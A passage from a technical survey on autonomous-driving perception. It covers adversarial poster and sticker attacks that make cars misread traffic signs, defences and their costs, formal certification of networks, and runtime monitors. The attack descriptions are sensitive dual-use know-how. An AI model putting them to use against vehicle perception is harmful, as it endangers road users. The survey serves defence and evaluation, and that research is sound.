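Ma, Wang and colleagues used an image generator to make posters that look like artwork or advertisements to people but that networks recognise as traffic signs (*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, November 2025). They tested the posters on cars from two leading brands to try to make the cars display a 5 km/h limit or a warning about children crossing.

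Ma and colleagues drove each car past a poster ten times per scenario, with the poster either ahead of the car or to one side. Between runs, they moved the car away and cleared its memory so that an earlier success could not carry over. The car displayed the false sign in 97 per cent of runs. The paper doesn't give the total number of runs, but 29 successes in 30 would round to 97 per cent.

The 97 per cent is consistent with the 6.7 per cent for hidden signs, because a car that stores detected signs has to detect a false one only once, and because the cars and methods differed. In a survey of 121 people, 21 per cent thought the images contained a real sign, so most drivers would probably notice the display was wrong if they looked at it. A system that brakes automatically could respond before they did. In a simulator, a false stop sign made a car stop in all ten runs.

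### Defences and their costs

One defence searches each image for suspicious areas and covers them before the network processes it. Ma and colleagues tried three such programs against their own posters. With NutNet, the attack's success rate fell to 44 per cent, but the network detected only 4 per cent of real signs. With NAPGuard, the network detected 97 per cent of real signs, but the attack succeeded 83 per cent of the time.

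Another defence is to change the training. In adversarial training, the program searches for a harmful alteration of each training image and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered version:

minimise over w the average of max L(f(x + δ, w), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

This takes a lot of computation because every training step includes a search. It also tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary images, according to *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026).

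Their own method, LAMDA, published in August 2026, needs no altered images. A language model describes each sign in words, such as a white sign with a red border and the number 50. A second model turns the descriptions into lists of numbers, and training pushes the classifier's internal representation of each image towards the list for the correct sign. Another loss term uses the similarity between class names. After training, engineers discard the language parts, so the classifier needs no extra computation in the car.

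MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested four kinds of network on German and American signs altered with shadows, patches of light or printed stickers. Accuracy on altered images rose in all 24 combinations of network, sign set and alteration, by 1.0 to 13.2 percentage points. The table shows the largest gain for each alteration.

| Alteration | Signs and network | Correct with ordinary training | Correct with LAMDA |
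|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | German, ResNet-18 | 61.4% | 73.9% |
| Light | American, ResNet-34 | 42.3% | 55.5% |
| Stickers | American, ResNet-34 | 56.8% | 64.6% |

Even when trained with LAMDA, these networks misread at least a quarter of the altered signs. In a test with a real 35 mph sign and printed stickers, the four networks read the sign correctly in 12 of 16 photographs after LAMDA training, compared with 6 of 16 after ordinary training.

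On unaltered images, accuracy rose in seven of eight cases and fell by 0.23 points in the other. All four networks reached 99.99 per cent on the German signs, or about one error in the whole test set. A result this good needs independent confirmation, partly because it could occur if frames of the same sign were in both the training and test sets.

Each of nine other defences reduced accuracy in at least one case. Compressing the images raised one network's accuracy on signs with stickers by 8.7 points but lowered it on signs with shadows by 11.8. Averaging the outputs for several noisy copies of the image lowered another network's accuracy on unaltered American signs by 71.8 points. The nine did not include adversarial training, which MohajerAnsari and colleagues call the most widely adopted defence. They designed the alterations to fool other, fixed networks. Alterations designed to fool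 the LAMDA networks themselves would probably do more damage, but the researchers leave that test to future work.

### Do rare attacks matter?

People often object that hardly anyone attacks road signs this way, and that a vandal can simply cover a stop sign. None of these studies counted attacks on public roads. Eykholt and colleagues call graffiti on signs common, but ordinary graffiti isn't made by searching for a pattern that makes a network misread the sign. Wang and colleagues' tests also support the objection, since most alterations failed on cars whose networks the researchers didn't know.

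But the number of attacks understates the number of cars at risk, because cars with the same network and software tend to make the same mistake. One altered sign can affect every car of a vulnerable model that passes it. If 5,000 cars a day use the road and 4 per cent of them are that model, cars of that model would pass the sign 200 times a day. An error rate measured in ordinary driving doesn't cover this case, because somebody has chosen the input to cause a mistake.

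Defenders of this research also argue that attacks expose weaknesses that natural scenes can trigger. The shadow and light tests give this some support. With ordinary training, the German-sign networks classified 96 to 99.5 per cent of unaltered images correctly, but only 57 to 71 per cent of images with a chosen shadow. Trees and bridges cast shadows too, but because a computer searched for the ones tested, the results show that harmful shadows exist, not how often a car would meet one.

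Some evidence also suggests that resistance to one kind of change may not extend to others. Image compression helped against stickers but made performance worse against shadows. In the weather tests by Martínez-Martínez and colleagues, a network trained to resist tiny pixel changes still did badly in heavy snow. A network's score under attack is therefore a poor substitute for tests in real shade, glare and snow. To find out how far the weaknesses overlap, researchers could rank signs by the smallest alteration that changes their label, then check whether cars misread the most fragile ones more often in ordinary driving.

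## What can be proved about a network's output?

A certificate is a mathematical proof that a network's output stays within limits for every input in a stated set. It can rule out harmful alterations within that set, which a search for them can't do.

For a traffic-sign classifier, the set usually consists of all images within distance r of a chosen image x, meaning that no pixel value differs by more than r. If t is the true label and z are the raw scores, the certificate establishes that

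zₜ(x′) − zₖ(x′) > 0 for every other label k and every image x′ within distance r of x

The difference on the left is the margin. Nobody could check it image by image, because even if each value may change by only one level out of 255, the number of possible altered versions of a 48-by-48 colour image has about 3,300 digits.

Proving that the network's label is correct also requires knowing the true label. Nobody knows it while the car is driving, so the same calculation can then show only that all nearby images would get the same label. For example, if the network reads a 30 sign as an 80, the calculation can prove that it would read every nearby image as an 80 too.

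### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units that replace negative numbers with zero:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

m = 2h₁ − 3h₂

The output m is the margin of the true label over the only other label. At the input (1, 1), h₁ is 2, h₂ is 0 and the margin is 4, so the network classifies it correctly. Suppose each coordinate can change by up to r = 0.5.

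The simplest method passes intervals through the network. Both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1.5, so their sum lies between 1 and 3 and their difference between −1 and 1. So h₁ lies between 1 and 3, and h₂ between 0 and 1. The margin is therefore at least 2 × 1 − 3 × 1 = −1 and at most 2 × 3 − 3 × 0 = 6. Because this range includes both negative and positive values, it doesn't show whether the margin is always positive.

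No allowed input actually gives a margin of −1, because h₁ is 1 only when x₁ is 0.5, and h₂ is 1 only when x₁ is 1.5. Computing intervals takes little more computation than running the network twice, but it doesn't account for both hidden units depending on the same x₁. In a deep network, this happens again at every layer, and the final range is often far too wide to be useful.

### Splitting into cases

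Exact search avoids the problem by treating each hidden unit as either active (its sum is positive) or inactive (its output is zero). In the example, h₁ is always active, so only h₂ needs splitting. If h₂ is inactive, the margin is 2x₁ + 2x₂, which is at least 2. If it is active, the margin is

2(x₁ + x₂) − 3(x₁ − x₂) = 5x₂ − x₁

which is at least 5 × 0.5 − 1.5 = 1. The margin is positive in both cases, so the certificate holds. When a certificate is impossible, exact search finds an input that breaks it. With r = 0.7, the input (1.7, 0.3) has a margin of −0.2.

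The drawback is that n undecided units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. Solvers can discard many cases at once, but the time they need is hard to predict. Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, used exact search on networks that suggest how a car should move on a motorway. The input to these networks is 84 numbers about the car, the vehicles around it and the road, rather than an image. The researchers wanted to know how fast a network might suggest moving left when another vehicle is already on the left.

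| Units in each of four layers | Highest suggested speed to the left | Time to find it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 m/s | 5 s |
| 20 | 0.47 m/s | 549 s |
| 25 | 2.11 m/s | 28 s |
| 40 | 1.96 m/s | 646 s |
| 50 | 1.73 m/s | 13,351 s |
| 60 | not found | timed out |

The solver took far less time on the network with 25 units per layer than on the one with 20. For the largest network, it couldn't find the highest sideways speed, but it proved in about three hours that the speed never exceeds 3 m/s. This guarantee is weak, because a car moving sideways at 3 m/s crosses a 3.5-metre lane in 1.2 seconds. Cheng and colleagues were surprised that networks trained on the same data differed in whether they met the safety requirement. A proof about one version therefore has to be repeated after retraining.

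### Linear bounds

Most current tools work between these two extremes. If a hidden unit's sum a lies between −1 and 1, a straight line bounds its output from above:

max(0, a) ≤ (a + 1) / 2

In the example, a is x₁ − x₂. Because h₂ lowers the margin, replacing it with this upper line gives a safe lower bound:

m ≥ 2(x₁ + x₂) − 3(x₁ − x₂ + 1) / 2 = 0.5x₁ + 3.5x₂ − 1.5

The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are 0.5, where it equals 0.5. This proves the certificate without splitting, because x₁ stays in the formula until the end and so can't take two values at once.

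With r = 0.6, the linear bound falls to −0.2 and no longer settles the question. A branch-and-bound tool then splits one undecided unit, computes new linear bounds for each half, and keeps splitting only the halves that remain undecided, though one split is enough here.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin, r = 0.5 | Lower bound, r = 0.6 | Proves the certificate for r below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 | −2 | 0.40 |
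| Linear bounds | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.57 |
| Linear bounds and one split | 1 | 0.4 | 0.67 |

No proof can succeed for r above 0.67, because harmful inputs exist. Given unlimited time, branch and bound on a network like this one gives the same answer as exact search, but in practice it often runs out of time without an answer.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no access to the network's hidden units. It adds random noise to every pixel value, runs the network, repeats this many times and takes the most common label. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved how far an image can change before this majority label can change. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the top label appears with probability at least p (more than one half), the label is safe for every alteration δ with

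√(Σᵢ δᵢ²) < σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. (A slightly stronger version also uses the runner-up's probability.)

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label. With 99.9 per cent confidence, p is then at least 0.993, and the radius is 0.25 × 2.46, or about 0.62. This distance combines the changes to all pixels. If the change is spread evenly over the 6,912 values of a 48-by-48 image, each value can move by about 1.9 levels out of 255. A sticker that covers 10 by 10 pixels and changes each of their values by half the range produces a distance of 8.7, about 14 times the radius. Using 100,000 copies, all with the same label, would raise the radius only to about 0.95.

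The method works on networks of any size, but its guarantee applies to the majority label, not to the original network's output. The guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong because it is based on a sample. At 30 frames a second, 1,000 noisy copies per frame would require 30,000 network runs a second for one sign. The network must also classify noisy images correctly, which one of the networks tested by MohajerAnsari and colleagues did very badly.

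### Results on traffic signs

Researchers compare verification tools at VNN-COMP, a yearly competition that began in 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs, a property to prove and a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results for 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

One set of questions concerns three traffic-sign classifiers trained on GTSRB, the German benchmark. Their designers limited most of the weights to +1 and −1 to save memory and energy. The networks classify 96.5, 95.3 and 81.5 per cent of German signs correctly. For three images per network, the tools had to prove that the label stays correct when every pixel value may change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 levels. This gives 45 questions, and the tools had up to eight minutes for each.

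| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vibecheck | 0 | 22 | 23 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 1 | 44 |

None of the tools with results on this set proved a certificate, and the other ten tools have no results on it. Ladner and colleagues count timeouts and technical failures together as undecided questions.

The 36 refutations are evidence more about the networks than about the tools, because no tool can prove a false property. A harmful change of 3 levels is also allowed when the limit is 5, so the refutations must include most of the properties with small limits. At least six of the nine images have a version within 5 levels of the original that the network mislabels. In *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), α,β-CROWN refuted many of the same properties in about 8.5 seconds each.

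The nine undecided questions may be hard partly because these networks simplify their arithmetic by using hidden units whose output jumps from −1 to +1 when the sum crosses zero. If the possible sums include zero, the unit's output could be either value, and a linear bound on such a jump is much looser than on the units in the worked example.

Networks can be easier to certify if engineers train them for it. Ladner and colleagues describe six such networks for small images of everyday objects. One classified 83.5 per cent of images correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 66.0 per cent for changes of up to 2 levels. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8 levels, classified 57.2 per cent correctly and was certified on 35.5 per cent. Training for the larger range reduced the number of correct answers by almost a third. Even 8 levels is much less than the effect of ordinary shade.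 Across the six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 attempts reached the time limit of 1,000 seconds.

Tools do much better when fewer inputs can vary. In another VNN-COMP set, apparently built on a Chinese collection of traffic signs, only two numbers vary, while the German signs have between 2,700 and 12,300 varying pixel values. Four tools settled all 39 questions in the two-number set, proving 11 and refuting 28.

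### Mistakes in the proofs

Verification tools can contain bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results from NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN, which won the competition. Agate had 955, many because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples.

A false proof is hard to detect unless another tool finds a counterexample. On one set of 200 questions, the tool ACT reported 200 proofs, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may be better at these questions, but the organisers' scoring would probably have missed any false proofs, because the people who designed the set had already removed most images with known counterexamples. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) identifies errors in both the design and the code of earlier certifiers, and presents a certifier that has itself been formally verified.

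Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, so the certified margin has to be large enough to cover the chip's rounding errors. Converting the network to 8-bit numbers is a larger change, and a certificate for the original network doesn't carry over to the converted one, so engineers need to certify the version they install.

### Brightness, rotation and camera motion

Allowing every pixel to change independently includes many images that no camera would record. A change in brightness moves all pixels together, and one number b describes it. In the worked example, the inputs become 1 + b and 1 + b, so h₂ is always zero and

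m = 2(2 + 2b) = 4 + 4b

The margin stays positive for every b above −1, the point at which both inputs reach zero. Independent changes of 0.7 can therefore make the network misclassify, but no change in brightness short of total darkness can. To prove the brightness result, a tool has to keep b in its formulas. If it replaces b with a separate interval for each pixel, it is again allowing the pixels to change independently.

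Rotation is harder to certify because each pixel in the turned image is a blend of its neighbours, and the blend changes in a complicated way with the angle. Mislav Balunović and colleagues published a method for certifying networks against such geometric changes in 2019. Methods of this kind divide the range of angles into short steps, bound every pixel's value within each step, and then certify the steps separately. Combining changes multiplies the number of cases, so a thousand steps each for rotation, scale and brightness would produce a billion combinations to certify.

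For camera motion, engineers also need a three-dimensional model of the scene, since near objects move more in the image than distant ones. The MetaRoom set in VNN-COMP uses detailed scans of indoor objects. The best tools proved 93 of its 100 claims and refuted six, but the camera movements are tiny, such as 0.01 millimetres along one axis or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. A car at 108 km/h travels a metre between frames if its camera records 30 per second. Covering that metre would take 50,000 proofs, each reaching 0.01 millimetres in both directions.

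### Lane detectors and steering networks

A lane detector has no competing labels, so its certificate limits how far the output can move. If y is the lateral offset that the network returns, the proof shows that

|y(x′) − y(x)| ≤ Δ for every image x′ within distance r of x

Interval and linear bounds work here too, because they produce a range for any output. But Δ limits only how far the output can move from its value on the original image, so the error relative to the true lane could be as large as the original error plus Δ. If the detector follows a tar seam half a metre from the line, a certificate with Δ = 5 centimetres allows errors of up to 55 centimetres. A controller designed for a maximum lane error would need to use the 55-centimetre figure.

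Proofs for camera-based steering remain difficult. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) lists several ways researchers have made proofs manageable for lane tracking and runway landing, including simpler networks and simplified models of how images form. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) describes one attempt to train a network with verification in mind and concludes that making driving networks easy to verify is still an open problem.

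### A generator in place of the camera

Even a strong proof about a network's output on one image guarantees little about a whole drive, because each steering command changes the next image. To prove anything about this closed loop, engineers need to know which images the camera could record from each position. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) replaces the camera with a second network trained to generate these images, and applies the method to an aircraft taxiing on the ground.

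Let s be the aircraft's sideways position and heading, and let v be a few numbers that stand for other variation in the scene. The generator G produces an image from s and v, the controller C turns the image into a steering command, and a model f of the aircraft gives its next state:

s(next) = f(s, C(G(s, v)))

Together, G and C act as one network with a few inputs instead of thousands of pixels. Engineers can divide the possible states into small cells and compute bounds on the steering command in each cell for every allowed value of v. They use these bounds to work out which cells the aircraft could reach next, and repeat the calculation until no new cells appear. If no reachable cell is off the taxiway, the modelled aircraft can never leave it.

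Verification is much easier with fewer inputs. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) inspired a VNN-COMP set that uses the taxiing controller joined to its generator, with four inputs. In each of the 60 problems, a tool must prove or refute that the steering command stays close to a simple linear formula, which would make the motion easier to analyse. Several tools settled all 60, proving 59 and refuting one.

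These proofs depend on the image generator. A proof doesn't cover a kind of glare that the generator can't produce, and it may fail for a vehicle that is actually safe if the generator produces images that could never occur. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) describes a basic conflict between a generator's extra inputs, which are designed to create variety, and a proof, which needs a narrow set of physically realistic images. Any error in the image set also enters again at every step of the loop.

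Another VNN-COMP set tests a generator more directly. The generator draws a vehicle at a requested distance ahead, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The tools had to prove that the two distances agree within a small tolerance. The best tools proved this in eight of 21 cases and refuted it in 12. Either network could be at fault in the refuted cases, but a proof about braking would be of little use if the generator drew the vehicle at the wrong distance.

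### The racing car

A small racing car provides a test of what happens when the sensor model is wrong. In *Case Study*, Ivanov and colleagues (2019) set out to verify a network that steers the car through a hallway with right-angled bends. The network's only input comes from a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. To keep the proof manageable, they assumed constant throttle.

This sensor needs no generator, because geometry gives the distance to the wall in each direction. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) sets out a model of the same system:

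X(t + 1) = f(X(t), N(Y(t)))

Y(t) = g(X(t), W(t))

X is the car's position, speed and heading, and N is the network. Y consists of 21 distance readings, each equal to the true distance plus limited random noise W.

The controllers had a number of accidents on the real car, according to *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023). Metal and other reflective surfaces deflected some laser beams, so the readings showed gaps where there were walls. When Ivanov and colleagues covered these surfaces, the number of accidents fell significantly.

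These accidents show that the proof's assumption was false in that hallway, since a false gap in a wall is much larger than the noise the model allows. They don't contradict the proof about the model. With a LiDAR, engineers can check the assumption by comparing each recorded reading with the true distance. With a camera, they would have to search the generator's inputs for a setting that reproduces each recorded image, then decide how close the match must be. Camera images depend on lighting, weather and paint as well as geometry, so a camera model can be wrong in more ways.

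### Why "every wet stop sign" has no certificate

Suppose a supplier certified every GTSRB test image for changes of up to 2 levels in each pixel value. A new photograph of a wet stop sign would almost certainly fall outside all 12,630 certified neighbourhoods, because a difference of 3 levels in a single pixel value is enough to exclude it from one. The certified share would still estimate how often the network will be both correct and locally stable on the roads where the car will drive, if the test images represent those roads. No proof can establish that they do.

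To prove something about every wet stop sign, engineers would need a formula that separates images of wet stop signs from all other images. With such a formula, they could recognise wet stop signs without the network. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* notes that there is no established method for mathematically describing the range of images a system may encounter.

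Engineers can fully describe the inputs to some other parts of a driving system. In *nn-dependability-kit*, Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018) consider a network that chooses which vehicle an adaptive cruise control should follow. Its input has ten slots for detected vehicles, some of which may be empty. One requirement is that the network never chooses an empty slot. Simple inequalities describe both the allowed inputs and the forbidden outputs, so a tool can search all the allowed inputs for a violation.

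The same toolkit measures how image alterations such as fog, snow and noise affect a network trained on GTSRB. On one image, noise cut the score for the correct sign from 100 to 16.6 per cent. These tests cover only the altered images that the toolkit generates.

A generator can narrow the gap between such tests and a proof. One VNN-COMP benchmark joins a classifier of handwritten digits to a generator trained to slant them, and the best tools proved 64 of its 72 claims and disproved the other eight. Engineers could try the same with a generator that adds rain to stop signs, like the weather networks in Robey's work. A proof would then cover every degree of rain that the generator can add to the chosen photographs. Engineers would still need to photograph signs in real rain to check whether the generated rain is realistic.

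## Can the car tell when its network is unreliable?

A proof about a network's behavior covers only the inputs that engineers could describe in advance. For other inputs, the car needs to detect bad outputs while driving. A runtime monitor is a separate check that runs alongside the network and flags outputs that the rest of the car should not use. Like the network, it has no access to the true label, so it has to rely on indirect evidence.

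### High confidence on unfamiliar images

The simplest monitor would flag every output with a confidence score below, say, 0.9. This catches many errors on borderline images, such as a distant sign that could be a 30 or an 80. It is much less useful when an image is unlike anything in the training set, because nothing in the training procedure sets the score for such an image. The Lamarr Institute's *Uncertainty estimation* calls uncertainty from gaps in the training data epistemic. The other main type, aleatoric uncertainty, comes from ambiguity in the image itself.

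Moving away from the training data can even raise the score. In the first section's example, raw scores of 1, 3 and 4 gave "80" a confidence of 0.705. If an odd image doubles those scores to 2, 6 and 8, the confidence rises to 0.88, and if it triples them to 3, 9 and 12, the confidence reaches 0.95, although the image contains no more evidence of an 80. Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that when an input moves far enough from the training data, in nearly any direction, common types of network become almost certain of some label. Pixel values have limits, so a camera image can't move arbitrarily far, but the effect may help explain why Mishra and colleagues' classifier gave unlisted signs wrong labels with high confidence. Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues write in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* that generally very accurate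 networks often fail to detect when they may be wrong.

### Missed failures and false alarms

Most monitors produce a risk score, and engineers choose the threshold above which it raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more failures but also flags more correct outputs. Let q be the share of outputs that are wrong, s the share of wrong outputs that the monitor flags, and a the share of correct outputs that it flags. The share of alarms that are genuine is then

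P(wrong | alarm) = s × q / (s × q + a × (1 − q))

Suppose a classifier misreads one sign in 1,000, and its monitor flags 90 per cent of the misread signs and 2 per cent of the others. Out of 100,000 signs, the classifier misreads 100, and the monitor flags 90 of them. The monitor also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 correctly read signs. Only 90 of the 2,088 alarms, or 4.3 per cent, are genuine. To make half of them genuine, engineers would have to cut false alarms from 2 per cent of correctly read signs to 0.09 per cent without missing any more errors.

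In rain so heavy that the classifier misreads 40 per cent of signs, 97 per cent of the same monitor's alarms would be correct if s and a stayed the same. Improving a network therefore makes its monitor's alarms less likely to be correct, because the network makes fewer errors.

Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, want a monitor to be sensitive (it catches dangerous cases), tolerant (it doesn't intervene needlessly) and simple enough to verify. A monitor could be perfectly sensitive by never letting the car move, or perfectly tolerant by never intervening. They argue that a conventional monitor needs its own sophisticated perception system to be both, and that such a system would probably be too complex to verify.

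### Kinds of monitor

Engineers can adjust the confidence scores before using them. A common method, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by a constant T, which engineers choose using images they kept out of training. With T = 2, raw scores of 1, 3 and 4 become 0.5, 1.5 and 2, and the top confidence falls from 0.705 to 0.55, but the label stays the same. One value of T can't suit all conditions, though, because calibration can get much worse in bad weather, as it did in Martínez-Martínez and colleagues' snow tests.

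Another approach is to train several networks from different random starting weights and compare their outputs. If three of five networks output "80" and two output "30", the monitor raises an alarm. Five networks need five times the computation of one. They also learn from the same training data, so if a sign is missing from that data, all five may give it the same similar-looking sign's label.

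A monitor can also measure how far an image is from the training data. It records the network's internal values for the training images, fits a statistical description to them, and calculates how improbable a new image's values are. But an unfamiliar image isn't necessarily difficult to classify. A clean 50 sign in front of a strange building may be easy to read, while a smudged 3 that looks like an 8 may produce typical values.

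A car can check its network by comparing the outputs from consecutive frames, since the scene changes little between them. If the car drifts sideways at no more than one metre per second, a lane line can't move more than about 3 centimetres relative to the car in a thirtieth of a second. If the detected line jumps half a metre in that time, at least one of the two detections is wrong, unless the network has switched to another line. Such checks catch errors that come and go between frames, but they miss a snow-covered sign that the network misreads the same way in every frame.

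Finally, the car can compare the network's output with another source, such as a map, a laser scanner or ordinary image processing. This works best when the two sources fail for different reasons. For example, glare can affect two networks that use the same camera, but not a map.

Most of these checks assess one component at a time. Wodtko, Griebel and colleagues (2025) found no common framework for combining the checks' results across a whole driving system, and proposed one in *A Unified Self-Assessment Framework for Autonomous Driving Stacks Using Subjective Logic*.

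### Uncertainty wrappers for traffic signs

Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, have developed a monitor, called an uncertainty wrapper, that attaches an upper bound on the probability of error to each output. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) introduced the method using traffic-sign recognition as an example. The wrapper uses information about the conditions in which the camera took the image and needs no access to the classifier's weights.

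*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes how to build a wrapper that estimates a classifier's uncertainty. Engineers list factors that could spoil an image, such as rain or a dirty lens, and give the car a way to detect each one, such as a rain sensor or another network. A training program then builds a decision tree that sorts images into groups with similar error rates. One group might be "daylight, no rain, clean lens". The engineers run the classifier on a fresh set of images, count the errors in each group and calculate an upper bound on its error rate. Another part of the wrapper checks, for instance by GPS, whether the car is in a place where the classifier is meant to work.

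If a group contains n independent images and the classifier reads all of them correctly, the upper bound at 99.9 per cent confidence is

u = 1 − 0.001^(1/n)

This gives a u of 3.4 per cent for 200 images and 0.69 per cent for 1,000. If the fresh images represent the conditions of use, the classifier's error rate in that group is, with 99.9 per cent confidence, no higher than u. The bound applies to the group as a whole, so a sign with a sticker gets the same bound as a clean sign in the same weather, unless the engineers included stickers among the factors.

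*Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, by Kläs and Jöckel, gives an example in which the classifier detects a speed limit of 50 in three situations. The wrapper's upper bound on the chance of error is 0.2 per cent in one, 1.7 per cent in another and 100 per cent in the third, which is no guarantee.

The bounds can change abruptly when a small change in one factor, such as an increase in distance from 14.9 to 15.1 metres, moves an image into another group. Gerber and colleagues tested five smoother alternatives on simulated images of pedestrians. The most promising averaged many decision trees, but it was harder to interpret and took more computation.

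In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023), Groß, Kläs and colleagues extended the wrapper to several frames of the same sign. They took 1,307 approaches to signs from GTSRB's training images and divided them at random into sets for training, calculating the bounds and testing. They added nine effects to the images, including rain, haze, dirt and motion blur. For the bounds and test sets, they based the combinations of these effects on German weather records and street locations, and used ten consecutive frames from each approach.

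The classifier misread 7.9 per cent of single frames. A majority vote over the frames so far reduced the error rate to 3.7 per cent by the tenth frame. If errors had been independent and equally likely in every frame, fewer than 0.1 per cent of the ten-frame votes would have been wrong. Groß and colleagues attribute the difference to conditions that stay constant or change slowly as the car approaches a sign.

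The same dependence makes the vote's chance of being wrong hard to calculate. If two frames each have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, multiplying those probabilities gives the vote a 1 per cent chance, which is far too low if the same dirt spoiled both frames. The new wrapper instead gives a second decision tree four additional facts about the approach: the share of frames that agree with the vote, the number of frames so far, the number of different labels, and the total certainty of the frames that agree.

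Groß and colleagues compared the methods by Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability of an error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 for a correct label). Lower scores are better in both columns below.

| Output and how its error probability is estimated | Brier score | Part due to overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single frame, original wrapper | 0.0661 | 0.000007 |
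| Vote, estimate from the latest frame | 0.0498 | 0.000039 |
| Vote, product of all frames' estimates | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Vote, highest estimate of any frame | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Vote, lowest estimate of any frame | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Vote, time-series wrapper | 0.0356 | 0 |

The time-series wrapper guaranteed, with 99.9 per cent confidence, an error rate of at most 0.72 per cent for 65.9 per cent of the outputs. That still allows up to about one error in 140 outputs. The original wrapper, which used single frames, had a lowest bound more than twice as high, and that bound covered only about half as many outputs. Groß and colleagues found that two of the four facts, the share of agreeing frames and the total certainty, were enough to reach the best score.

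The guarantee may be weaker than it appears. The roughly 110,000 images behind the bounds show only 392 approaches, each in 28 weather settings and ten frames. If the calculation treated the images as independent, the bounds would be too low, although it is reassuring that a test on a separate set of signs found no overconfidence. The test also used only images from within the intended conditions and left out the part of the wrapper that checks whether those conditions are met. The results therefore don't show how well the wrapper would handle an unlisted sign or a kind of dirt that wasn't simulated.

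*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compared the uncertainty wrapper with conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels, such as "30 or 80", that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The wrapper gave more reliable error probabilities for single labels, but conformal prediction was not designed for that task. For sets of labels, a combination of the two methods adapted best to differences between images.

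### Monitors for a lane network

Many researchers have built monitors that use a network's internal values, reasoning that these contain signs of difficulty that the final output lacks. In September 2026, Advani and colleagues tested this idea on LaneSegNet, the lane-mapping network described earlier. A frame counted as a failure if its geometric error, averaged over the lanes' centrelines and edges, exceeded 0.5 metres. Missed or falsely detected lanes did not count.

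Each monitor's score is how often it assigned a higher risk to a randomly chosen failed frame than to a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect monitor would score 1.

| Information the monitor uses | Score | Frames flagged | Mean error in the other frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from training data, camera features | 0.679 | 29.1% | 0.462 m |
| Distance from training data, overhead-view features | 0.729 | 15.9% | 0.472 m |
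| Internal values, trained to predict failures | 0.780 | 32.3% | 0.437 m |
| Predicted lanes only, trained to predict failures | 0.825 | 33.2% | 0.429 m |
| Predicted lanes and internal values | 0.811 | 35.7% | 0.419 m |

The network's internal values predicted failures, but less well than its predicted lanes alone. The best monitor used 167 numbers calculated from those lanes, including their confidence, length, curvature, smoothness and width. Adding the internal values changed its score by −0.014, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.035 to 0.008, so they gave no clear benefit. If this holds for other lane networks, a car maker could build a useful monitor for a supplier's lane detector without access to its weights.

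Even this monitor missed many failures. After it rejected the riskiest 20 per cent of frames, 33 per cent of the remaining frames were failures. After it rejected 40 per cent, the figure was still 23 per cent.

In a network that plans the car's path, Advani and colleagues found that the internal values again added no clear benefit. A monitor given only the driving command, such as an instruction to turn, scored 0.795 at predicting when the planned path would point in the wrong direction. But it had mostly learned to identify turns, where such errors are common, from straight roads, where they are rare. On strongly curved paths, all the monitors performed close to chance.

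The audit covers only two networks and fairly simple monitors, and a more elaborate monitor might get more from the internal values. But a study doesn't show that a monitor needs these values if it reports only how well they predict failure.

### The lane status in production cars

Drivers can't see a network's internal values, but many cars have a dashboard symbol that shows whether the car has detected the lane. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues tested how reliable this symbol was, using the same 39,800 seconds of driving in 13 models from three makes as in their comparison of faded and clear markings.

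They combined three imperfect signals: the dashboard status, whether openpilot's confidence in the lane lines fell below 0.5, and whether the driver steered hard within the next three seconds. With a statistical model, they assumed that lane perception was either good or degraded in each second, and estimated how often each signal was wrong from how often the three agreed. By this estimate, lane perception was degraded in 13 per cent of the seconds, and the dashboard status flagged 47 per cent of those.

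| Make | Degraded seconds flagged | Low-confidence episodes never flagged | Silent seconds per hour |
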